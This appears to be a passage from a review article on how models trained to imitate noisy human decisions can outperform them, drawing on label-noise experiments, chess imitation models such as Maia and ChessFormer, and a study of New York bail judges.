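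Abreu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to hope for higher accuracy. A model can store every two-step answer separately, or it can store the single facts and chain them. They show that a learner that always picks the simplest fit will chain once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, set by the complexity that chaining adds. Here there were 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so the condition held unless chaining adds a great deal of complexity, yet accuracy was only 34%. The real model evidently did not always pick the simplest fit. Accuracy rose steadily with more two-step examples, but these are limited to questions that at least one expert can answer alone.

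Writing out the intermediate step helps because each step is then a fact that some expert wrote about. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this turns a problem of generalisation into one of selection. They do not address the discovery of new skills.

### One decision per case

In the invented encyclopedia, many experts write about the same fact, but in most real records only one person decides each case. Zhang and colleagues tested this second situation with a small artificial problem. Each case is a list of 100 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The true rule computes ten weighted sums of these numbers and assigns the case to the category with the largest sum. Five simulated experts apply the same rule, but with slightly wrong weights because random noise was added to them. The researchers gave each of 10,000 cases to one expert chosen at random, then trained a model of the same form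 as the rule on the experts' labels.

These five experts never guess. Each makes the same kind of mistake every time, but their weights are wrong in different ways. The model has to fit all five experts with a single set of weights, which pushes it towards a compromise. If it averaged their weights, the noise would shrink by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The model beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low. When they hardly differed, averaging had little noise to remove.

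The result shows that a model can pool decisions across different cases, at least when it can represent the true rule. Zhang and colleagues gave the model exactly the right form, which nobody can do for bail decisions.

### Training on labels that are mostly wrong

Studies of *label noise* test models with many more errors. Researchers take pictures whose contents are known, replace many of the labels at random, train a model on the result and test it on correct labels. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) did this with handwritten digits, corrupting each label once before training so that the model could not average several labels for one picture. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) kept all the correct labels and added up to 100 random ones for each.

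| Pictures | Wrong labels in training | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (Guan and colleagues) | 0% | 99.0% |
| Digits | 50% | 97.7% |
| Digits | 80% | 91.8% |
| Digits (Rolnick and colleagues) | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, small photos in 10 categories | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet, photos in 1,000 categories | 83% | 70% (right answer among the top five) |

In every row, the right label is still the most common one, as with the noisy expert of Proposition 3. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, if the errors are spread evenly across the wrong categories and the share of wrong labels is below (K−1)/K, where K is the number of categories. The limit is 90% for ten categories but only 50% for a yes-or-no decision such as bail.

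Rolnick and colleagues attribute the effect to how networks are trained. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the network in the direction that makes that batch's labels more probable. The adjustments from random labels roughly cancel because they point in different directions, while those from correct labels add up. More noise therefore weakens the useful signal without changing its direction, and larger batches help.

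A network needs more training data when a smaller share of the labels is correct. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, for a total of 22,000 labels. When each came with 50 random ones, it needed about 10,000 correct labels, for a total of 510,000.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favored one wrong digit. They used 20 noisy labels for every correct one and made that wrong digit increasingly common. Accuracy hardly changed until it was nearly as common as the right digit, as one would expect of a model that gives the most common answer.

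A flexible model can also memorise the wrong labels instead of averaging them out. *Self-distillation*, in which a second model trains on the first model's predictions, sometimes fixes this. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) analyses a case in which a fraction p of the labels is wrong. For small p, the first model is already 100% accurate. Over a middle range, the first model's accuracy is 1 − p and the second model's is 100%. That range ends before p reaches one half, and above it the second model is no better than the first.

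Random errors are easy to remove because they don't agree with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) varied whether the errors agreed. He trained small language models on solutions to mathematics problems, half of them right and half following a false rule. In some runs every wrong solution to a given type of problem used the same false rule, and in others the program drew the rule at random from a list.

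| False rules per type of problem | Right solution scores above a wrong one | Right solution's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% |
| 5 | 86% | 42% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% |

Krestnikov warns against reading the middle column as a preference for truth. The total probability of the right solution never rises. The wrong solutions divide their half among more alternatives, so each one becomes less probable. That is enough for denoising at low temperature, but the advantage disappears when everyone follows the same false rule. The column also overstates how often the right solution would come first, because it compares it with only one wrong solution at a time.

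Model size didn't change that in Krestnikov's main experiments. A larger model, with 86 million parameters, assigned correct solutions 59% of the probability against random errors, compared with the 50% that pure imitation would give, but 49% against a consistent false rule. The truth did prevail over one other false rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

### Agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

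Researchers who build language-processing systems often have several people, called *annotators*, label the same texts, and measure how often they agree. Many have treated this agreement as the highest score a machine could reach. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that make this claim. Neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established it. They did find 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored higher than the annotators' agreement, with a median score of .84 against a median agreement of .75. Because they were looking for such systems, their findings show that a system can exceed the agreement between annotators, but not how often this happens.

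Suppose an annotator would label a certain text "positive" 70% of the time. Two such annotators agree on it with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A model that always labels it "positive" agrees with either of them 70% of the time. The model's rate is higher because its label never varies, so only one annotator's noise can cause a disagreement.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) simulated two annotators whose probability of saying yes to a case depended on one number. Each labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. A simple model trained on their labels matched them better than they matched each other. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the model scored .67 against the annotators, who scored .58 against each other. On Cohen's kappa,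 which corrects agreement for chance, the figures were .35 and .16.

A second set of simulations tested conditions meant to make the model lose to the annotators. The annotators could have different thresholds for saying yes, be more consistent, or use a second number that the model never saw. Some runs also added noise to the model's answers. The model lost in only eight of the 54 combinations, and its answers were noisy in seven of those. In the eighth, the annotators were at their most consistent, shared the same threshold and relied most heavily on the hidden number. The model lost there because the annotators' answers had too little noise to offset the advantage of this private information. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

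Richie and colleagues measured agreement with the annotators, not with the truth. If both annotators make the same mistake, a model that copies it is scored as correct. Beating inter-annotator agreement therefore doesn't prove that a model is more accurate than the people who labelled its data.

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) raises the related objection that a classifier scoring higher than a reasonable simulation of a human may be learning the noise in that dataset rather than the task. Two of the statements that Boguslav and Cohen quote are also easier to defend, because they describe a limit only on our ability to *measure* performance. When the test labels are unreliable, a higher score might mean better judgment or a closer match to the annotators' habits.

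Annotators' accuracy does not, in general, limit the accuracy of a model trained on their labels. In the digit experiments, a model whose training labels were 20% correct reached 92%. *Rule Writing or Annotation* used annotators' accuracy, rather than their agreement, as the ceiling, and described it as effectively an upper bound for any system trained on their labels. Its seven annotators scored between 84 and 93 out of 100 against a reference set, and the systems came close to their own annotators' scores.

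*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) studies how agreement between annotators can put an upper limit on their accuracy, even when nobody knows the truth. In the simplest case, two equally accurate annotators err independently. They agree whenever both are right, so their accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their agreement. If they agree on 64% of cases, each is right on at most 80%. Shared errors raise agreement, so the limit still holds but becomes looser.

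### How people's errors differ from simulated ones

Most of these simulations spread the errors evenly and independently, but people's errors cluster. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label the 50,000 training photos of CIFAR-10, three to a photo. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote cut this to 9%. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong categories, the vote would have left about 6%, so voting removed fewer errors than the simulations would suggest.

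With 100 categories instead of ten, 40% of the labels were wrong, and the mistakes were concentrated in a few categories that look alike. Workers mixed up snakes and worms about 20% of the time. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, which makes them trap cases.

Newer simulations are designed to reproduce these patterns. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) produces wrong labels by degrading the pictures, and the resulting disagreements resemble those of human labellers more closely than an older method's do. *AltRA-Test* (2026) gives each simulated annotator a personal bias and, in one setting, assigns half of all errors to a shared wrong answer.

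Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. When some models got a question wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. At least one model had the right answer on 98% of the questions, but reaching that score by selecting one model's answer to each question would have required knowing which model to trust each time.

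## Chess and other games, where strength can be measured

A chess model can play the same opponents as the people it learned from and earn a rating on the same scale, so comparing them doesn't require knowing the right move in each position. Most rating systems follow Elo's, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. A player who is d points ahead should average 1/(1+10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. That comes to 64% of the points for a lead of 100, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400.

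Most of the data come from Lichess, a free chess site whose players range from beginners to world champions. In 2020 their average rating was 1525, with 5% below 1000 and 10% above 2000 (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*).

### The clean-up effect

Researchers first saw clones, programs trained to copy people's decisions, outperform the people they copied in control tasks. In 1990, Donald Michie and colleagues trained a program to copy the way people balance a pole. Others did the same with crane operators and with pilots in flight simulators. Bratko (1997) reports that standard methods produced working clones in all these tasks, and that some clones surpassed the person they copied, which researchers called the *clean-up effect*. For example, clones of one pilot flew a simulated F-16 with tighter control than the pilot did.

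This fits the case of a single noisy expert. A person at the controls sometimes reacts late or overcorrects, and a clone fitted to thousands of recorded actions reproduces the typical response. But Sammut (2001) notes that the early clones were also brittle.

### Maia and its committee of players

Maia is a family of nine chess networks that predict the move a person would play instead of looking for the best one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg grouped Lichess games into 100-point rating ranges, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and trained one network on 12 million games from each range. The design comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, but Maia does no *search*, meaning that it doesn't try out moves and replies before choosing. It plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, equivalent to a temperature of zero.

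Each network learned to predict the winner as well as the next move, so the training was not quite pure behaviour cloning. Some information about results reached the layers that the two predictions share, but the win prediction plays no part in choosing a move.

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, an announcement on Lichess by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, says that each Maia plays above the rating range it was trained on. It compares Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out.

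The Maia bots' Lichess ratings support this at the bottom of the range. In November 2025, Lichess' *maia1* page listed games in which Maia 1100 was rated between 1409 and 1569. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of play, and the lower figures seem to come from faster games. Even the lowest is 210 points above the top of the training range, enough to score about 77% against the best players in that range.

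A Lichess player's blog post, *MAIA CHESS*, gives Maia 1900's rating in slow games as 1728, which is 172 points below the bottom of its training range. This is a single figure from one blog, and the rating of a bot that always plays its most probable move may be lowered by opponents who find a winning line and repeat it.

A larger test points the other way. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob et al., 2024; a different Zhang from the *Transcendence* paper) reports 7,483 fast games between several bots and 2,412 people on Lichess. One bot always used the Maia version closest to its opponent's rating. It performed at a rating of 1251 against 1100-rated players, and at 2138 against 2500-rated players, for whom the closest version was Maia 1900. The second figure is probably too high, because ratings calculated from such uneven games drift towards the opponent's. Another bot,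 which kept the same settings throughout, performed at 1799 against the 1100-rated players and at 2260 against the 2500-rated ones.

The committee effect looks real for Maia 1100, but the evidence on Maia 1900 is conflicting. The claim that every Maia model plays above the rating range of the players it was trained on is unproven.

Most versions of Maia best predict the moves of players slightly stronger than those they learned from. Maia 1100 is most accurate on players in the 1200s and Maia 1500 on players in the 1700s. A committee of 1100-rated players would show the same pattern, because the moves it chose by vote would resemble those of a slightly stronger player. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, which could produce this shift on its own.

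### Blunders that players share

Maia makes many of the mistakes that players at its level share. When a player commits a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. By the model's estimate, the blunder was the most common choice at that level in the positions where Maia predicted it, so a vote among those players would also have selected it.

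Each Maia best predicts the moves of players near its own level, which surprised CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia. The result means that many of these players' mistakes must follow a pattern. If weak players differed from strong ones only in making more random blunders, no model could have learned an 1100-rated style, because random blunders are impossible to predict. Anderson and colleagues give an example in which the weaker Maias choose a tempting pawn move that loses, and the versions from about 1500 upwards avoid it.

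McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained separate networks to predict whether a player would blunder, defined as a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the test positions were blunders, so guessing would score 50%. The best network scored 68% from the board alone and 72% when it also had details such as the players' ratings and remaining time. They then took positions that had come up more than ten times and predicted whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered there. Accuracy rose to 77%, perhaps because grouping the decisions reduces noise.

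Maia also keeps some habits that chess writers have documented in people. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with Leela, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, and compared the moves each recommended. The paper reports that Maia favoured captures and checks more than Leela did, which matches a known human bias towards forceful moves. The results for another human bias, a reluctance to move pieces backwards, were mixed.

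### ChessFormer and the best player in the data

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can beat the best player in its training data. They trained three 50-million-parameter models, called ChessFormer, on Lichess games from 2023. The games came from players rated up to 1000 for one model, up to 1300 for another and up to 1500 for the third.

ChessFormer processes a game as text, one character at a time. It was not given board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. The text of each training game ends with the result, so the training data here also included some information about outcomes, but the model does not have the result when it chooses a move.

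Each model played 100 games against each of three strength settings of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. To put the results on the Lichess scale, Zhang and colleagues had first rated the three settings by playing them against the Maia bots, which gave ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 1000 model a rating of about 1450.) At high temperatures neither exceeded its cap, which is consistent with Proposition 1. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

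A lead of 450 points means an expected score of about 93%, so the model capped at 1000 was much stronger than its best demonstrators. But those demonstrators were among the weakest players on Lichess. Going by the 2020 figures, a cap of 1000 admits only the bottom 5% of the site's players. The average is roughly 1500, which is about the level the model reached.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that this model had played at near-zero temperature. For each move it made, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same position at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

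| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain from lowering the temperature was 2.15 percentage points per move, but most of it came from large gains in a few positions, some above 5 points. In one position that the paper illustrates, the queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but the opponent then takes the queen. At temperature 1, the model gives these captures some probability. As the temperature falls, the probability concentrates on a safe pawn capture that also gives check.

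One would expect this if weak players play sensibly most of the time but make different blunders from one another. Removing those blunders also requires the model to pool moves from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues looked for such grouping in the network's internal states and found that positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together.

### Does diversity explain the failure at 1500?

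Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training data were less diverse. They propose that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. The model would then have less noise to remove.

As evidence, they measured how much players' moves varied in the same position. The measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose evenly among all legal moves. Moves varied most in games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500, as the explanation predicts.

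That evidence is thin because the measure only works on positions that many people have faced. Zhang and colleagues used about 3,000 positions for each cap, all of which had come up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Such positions come from the opening, the early middlegame and the endgame, so the measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions are unique.

The measure also counts harmless variety, such as when players divide evenly between two equally good moves and a vote wouldn't improve play. A vote helps only to the extent that the most common move is better than the average move. Stockfish could have estimated that difference for each cap, but the paper doesn't report it.

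Raising the cap also makes it harder to transcend, because the games capped at 1500 still include those of much weaker players. If Lichess ratings follow a bell curve that fits the 2020 figures, the average player is rated about 870 under a cap of 1000 and about 1250 under a cap of 1500. The third model could therefore have been 200 points stronger than its average demonstrator and still have failed to transcend.

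In simulations, researchers changed only how much the experts' mistakes differed, and this clearly affected the model. For chess, the diversity explanation is still a reasonable hypothesis, but three models aren't enough to establish it. A better test would train some models on games from a handful of players and others on the same number of games from thousands of players, all at the same rating.

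### When one mistake leads to another

Imitating chess play is harder than labelling separate pictures because each move affects which positions come next. If a mistake takes the model into a kind of position that people seldom reach, the human games it trained on contain few similar positions, and it may make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that, in familiar situations, an imitator departs from its demonstrator with probability ε at each step, and that the task lasts T steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be εT. In the worst case, the first mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong as well. A first mistake at step t then costs T−t+1 bad steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected total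 of at most

εT(T+1)/2

which grows with the square of the length of the task. For a game of 40 moves and a 1% chance of error, the expected number of mistakes is 0.4 without compounding and up to 8.2 with it. Compounding can also explain why the early clones were brittle, since a small disturbance could push them into situations that their human originals had never let arise.

Allie, the main bot in the study by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, shows a small effect of this kind. It learned from 91 million human games, again without being told the rules. When the king was in check, its preferred move was legal 100.0% of the time in positions from human games and 96.6% of the time in positions from games made of random moves.

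Chess models trained on ordinary players probably do better than the worst case. Those players blunder often, so the data include many bad positions and the moves people played from them. A low temperature also helps, because the model then seldom plays improbable moves.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe the same problem in a network trained to copy a chess program instead of people. The program searched before each move and the network did not, so the network playing alone reached different positions from those in its training games. They then trained it on games against itself, which gave it practice in the positions it actually reached. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose only from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly.

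### Moves that depend on calculation

Strong players also calculate what will follow a move before they play it, while a network without search chooses a move without looking ahead. If a player rejects a natural-looking move after seeing that it loses a piece four moves later, a model that predicts the natural move has missed some of the player's knowledge.

The results for Allie suggest that this matters a lot at the highest levels of play. Allie takes the two players' ratings as an input, so Zhang, Jacob and colleagues could set the strength of player it imitated. They tested four versions.

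| Version of Allie | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the opponent's level, temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Imitates a 2500-rated player, most probable move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Imitates the opponent's level, with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Imitates the opponent's level, with more search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

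A perfect imitator at temperature 1 should play as well as its average demonstrator. Allie comes close at the 1100 level, with a performance of 1134, but falls 364 points short at the 2500 level. It must therefore be failing to reproduce something that strong players do. Denoising by always choosing the most probable move recovers 124 of those points, about a third of the shortfall.

Adding search closed the remaining gap between Allie and the 2500-rated players. The last version examined about 50 continuations per move on average, and more when it predicted that a person would think for longer. It was no longer only a model of human decisions, because the search relied on Allie's estimates of who would win, which it had learned from the results of games.

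Carlson's *Matilda* (2026) directly tested whether calculation accounts for some of the residual. Matilda starts from the 16 moves to which Maia-3, the newest Maia, assigns the highest probabilities. Stockfish evaluates each move, and a small network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. Accuracy improved most where Maia-3's most probable move failed for tactical reasons and the player had avoided it.

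Secret use of a chess program would leave the same trace, and Carlson removed all accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. If this removed most of the cheaters, part of what Maia-3 fails to predict in elite players is skill. On Carlson's main measure of prediction, the gains were below 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800. This doesn't show that these players calculate less, because most of their moves had no Stockfish evaluations.

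For weaker players, some evidence points the other way. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a short search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The search was very shallow, so the result doesn't rule out that these players calculate.

Some of the remaining prediction error also comes from players' inconsistency. *Maia-2* (2024) points out that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position, so no model could predict every move.

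### AlphaGo and AlphaStar before they practised

Two of DeepMind's best-known programs began by imitating strong human players. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at the board game Go, started as a network trained on about 30 million positions from an online Go server (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, near the top of the server's scale. The network predicted 57% of their moves, but without search it was rated below Go programs ranked 6 dan. After practising against versions of itself, it won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate.

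AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players give thousands of orders in real time and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained it to imitate players, using 971,000 games by the top 22%. It then rated above 84% of all ranked players, which means it was better than only about the weakest quarter of the group it learned from. Further training through play raised it above 99.8% of ranked players.

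Unlike ChessFormer 1000, these imitators did not outperform the humans they were trained on. StarCraft games are very long, so mistakes have more chances to compound, and expert Go players read many moves ahead. Strong players also make fewer of the careless errors that averaging removes.

### Human-trained chess models in 2026

Maia-3 is now the best predictor of human chess moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Chessformer* and trained it on Lichess games from players of all levels. It predicts 57.1% of moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maias on the same test. Its design, also called Chessformer, is unrelated to the ChessFormer of Zhang and colleagues. Monroe and colleagues also report tournament victories over Stockfish by a version of Leela that uses the same design but learned from games between programs and searches before it moves.

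In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) compared many of these models by having each play 1,000 games against Stockfish at a fixed strength. Every model played its most probable legal move. Badanin set the models that accept a rating to imitate a player rated 2800. The comparison includes Badanin's own model, CHSM8, at several stages of training.

| Model | Training games | Rating on Stockfish's scale |
|---|---|---|
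| Maia-2 | People of many levels | 1657 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | People rated up to 1500 | 1733 |
| CHSM8 | People rated 1800 or higher | 1837 |
| CHSM8, trained further | Games with at least one player rated 2200 or higher | 1890 |
| CHSM8, then tuned to Magnus Carlsen | Carlsen's own online games | 1903 |
| Maia-3 | People of all levels | 2271 |

ChessFormer 1500's rating of 1733 does not prove that it beat its demonstrators. Badanin warns that this scale is not a Lichess rating, and the test considered only legal moves, while the original test penalized illegal attempts. In the same comparison, Chess-GPT, a network of the same size that also reads games character by character, rated 1873. So neither ChessFormer's size nor its way of reading games can by itself explain why it got no stronger.

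Ratings based on games against a single opponent are also less reliable than they look. CHSM8's rating is 104 points higher than ChessFormer 1500's, which implies a score of about 65% against it. In 1,000 games between the two, CHSM8 scored 86.5%, which corresponds to a lead of more than 300 points. Miłosz and colleagues cite a larger discrepancy, in a network that was rated 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 in a tournament against other programs. ChessFormer's ratings are based on games against Stockfish, whose ratings came from games against the Maia bots, so the exact size of ChessFormer's lead over its demonstrators is uncertain, although a lead of 450 points leaves a lot of room for error.

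CHSM8 also shows how little a network without search gains from better demonstrators. Further training on games by stronger players added 53 points. Tuning that model to Carlsen, one of the best players in history, added another 13, which is within the margin of error.

Badanin made 14 such models of individual players. The model of Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster known for his speed, came closest to its player. In tests of this tuning method, the share of Nakamura's moves that the model predicted rose from 54% to 57%. The finished model's rating fell from 1890 to 1850, the largest loss of the 14, perhaps because some of Nakamura's moves work only for a player who has calculated what comes next.

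## Court records: a model of bail judges that beat the judges

Bail judges have no ratings like those Lichess gives chess players, and court records show what happened after the ruling for only some defendants. Comparing judges with a model of their rulings therefore takes more care than playing a few hundred games of chess. Kleinberg and colleagues made the comparison using five years of records from New York City. Their paper is mostly about an algorithm trained on outcomes, but they also found that the predicted judge, a model trained only on judges' rulings, did better than the judges.

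### What the New York records contain

The records cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. In 758,027 of these cases, a judge had to decide whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. The researchers set aside about 200,000 cases for a final check and worked with the remaining 554,689. In 73.6% of those, the defendant went free before trial, either outright or by paying the bail the judge set. Of the defendants who went free, 15.2% failed to appear in court.

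New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court appearance, whereas most American jurisdictions also have judges consider danger to the public. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for whatever the law requires judges to predict. In the 2018 journal version, Kleinberg and colleagues report their best-known result as 24.7% less crime with no change in jailing rates, which therefore means 24.7% fewer missed court appearances. This result is for the algorithm trained on outcomes.

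The data included each defendant's age, most serious current charge and past record, with any earlier missed appearances. They also recorded race and ethnicity, which the researchers withheld from the algorithm. The judge also saw the full list of charges, the defendant's manner and clothing, and a recommendation based on a six-item checklist that covered, for example, whether the defendant had a phone, a job and somebody coming to court in support.

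### Outcomes that nobody observed

Every chess game has a result, but court records can't show whether a defendant who was jailed until trial would have missed a court date if released. This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that a human decided one way. If a model would release someone whom the judge jailed, we can't tell from the records whether the model or the judge was right.

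One way to fill the gap is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose young defendants with gang tattoos are high-risk and judges jail all of them, but the data don't record tattoos. The young defendants whom judges release then all lack tattoos, and using their record to estimate how the jailed ones would have behaved makes releasing all young defendants look much safer than it is. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), which also studies bail, warns that such estimates may be badly biased when judges act on unrecorded information.

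Outcomes are missing only for defendants whom the judge jailed. If the model would jail someone whom the judge released, the researchers know what that person did while free, and they can subtract any missed appearance from the total. They designed their main test so that the model only chooses whom to jail from among the people judges released.

### The contraction test

The test, called *contraction*, requires judges who differ in leniency but see similar defendants. New York nearly meets this condition, since strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The researchers found 577 such groups of cases with at least five judges in each. Within every group, they sorted the cases into fifths by how lenient the judge was. From most to least lenient, the fifths had release rates of 82.9%, 76.3%, 73.3%, 69.4% and 60.6%.

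The most lenient fifth of judges released 829 of every 1,000 defendants, and the second most lenient fifth released 763 of every 1,000 similar defendants. To test the predicted judge, the researchers start with the 829 and simulate jailing 66 of them, beginning with those to whom the model assigns the highest probability of jail. They then compare the number of missed court appearances among the remaining 763 with the number among the 763 whom the second fifth released. Everyone in the comparison was actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved. They test the algorithm trained on outcomes the same way, except that they start by jailing the people it predicts are most likely to miss court.

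Jailing more people reduces missed appearances even when they are chosen at random. Jailing 66 of the 829 by lottery would prevent 8.0% of missed appearances on average, because it would remove 8.0% of the people who could miss court. The table shows how far missed appearances fell below the most lenient judges' level at each amount of extra detention. The lottery column is calculated from the release rates, and the other figures come from the paper.

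| Judges compared | Extra detention (percentage points) | Lottery | Judges | Predicted judge | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 | 8.0% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 11.6% | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 16.3% | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 26.9% | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The predicted judge beat the real judges in every row, although it was never trained on which defendants came back to court. The judges' figures look worse when compared with the lottery column. By jailing an additional 6.6% of all defendants, the second fifth of judges prevented only slightly more missed appearances than a lottery would have. The predicted judge beat the lottery by 5.4 percentage points, nearly three times the judges' margin of 1.9.

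This comparison uses groups of judges, and each group has its own level of strictness. Beating a group is weak evidence that the predicted judge would beat the best judge in the city, which it would have to do to achieve what Zhang and colleagues call transcendence. Kleinberg and colleagues did compare individual judges with the algorithm trained on outcomes, which outperformed each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads.

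The predicted judge also had human help, because it chose only among people whom a lenient judge had already agreed to release. If one of the original thousand had muttered a threat at a witness, the lenient judge may well have jailed that person before the model was applied. So the test shows that a lenient judge followed by the model does better than a stricter judge alone. In a second exercise, the researchers had the model rank every defendant, including those whom judges had jailed, and estimated the missing outcomes. The predicted judge again did better than the judges but worse than the algorithm trained on outcomes, though that result depends on the estimates.

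### Half of the gain, or a third

Kleinberg and colleagues write that the predicted judge gets "roughly halfway" to the gain from jailing by predicted risk, which is right if the aim is to jail fewer people. To match the second fifth's 9.9% reduction, the predicted judge needed 4.7 points of extra detention instead of 6.6, or 1.9 points less. The algorithm trained on outcomes needed 2.8, or 3.8 points less, so the predicted judge achieved half of the algorithm's improvement.

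If the aim is fewer missed appearances at the same level of detention, the predicted judge achieves a smaller share of the gain, about a third. The predicted judge improved on the second fifth by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the algorithm trained on outcomes.

| Judges compared | Extra detention needed by the predicted judge to match them | Needed when trained on outcomes | Predicted judge's share of the saving in detention | Its share of the further fall in missed appearances |
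|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 4.7 | 2.8 | 50% | 34% |
| Third fifth | 6.8 | 4.2 | 52% | 39% |
| Fourth fifth | 10.6 | 6.8 | 43% | 34% |
| Strictest fifth | 16.6 | 11.2 | 51% | 48% |

The two measures differ because each place in jail prevents more missed appearances when the algorithm trained on outcomes fills it. Suppose each algorithm first matches the second fifth's result and then uses the places it has saved to jail more people. The predicted judge has saved 1.9 points, and using each point lowers missed appearances by about 1.8%. The algorithm trained on outcomes has saved twice as many, and each lowers missed appearances by about 2.7%.

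### Models of a single judge

The predicted judge learned from many judges, so its advantage might have come entirely from averaging out their individual quirks. In that case, the result would show the benefit of pooling judges' decisions, but not that any individual judge rules inconsistently.

To check this, the researchers trained a separate model on the rulings of each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. They then repeated the contraction test with the models of the seven busiest judges. All seven models chose better than the stricter judges had.

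Pooling across judges therefore can't be the whole explanation. A model of one judge still averages over that judge's good and bad days, as the formulas in Goldberg's study did for each psychologist. But Goldberg's study compared each formula with the person it imitated, while the seven models here were compared with groups that each contained a fifth of the judges. A model of a judge with unusually sound priorities could beat such a group even if it removed no noise. It would be a coincidence if all seven of the busiest judges had such priorities, so noise within each judge's rulings remains the likelier explanation. Comparing each judge with his or her own model would provide stronger evidence.

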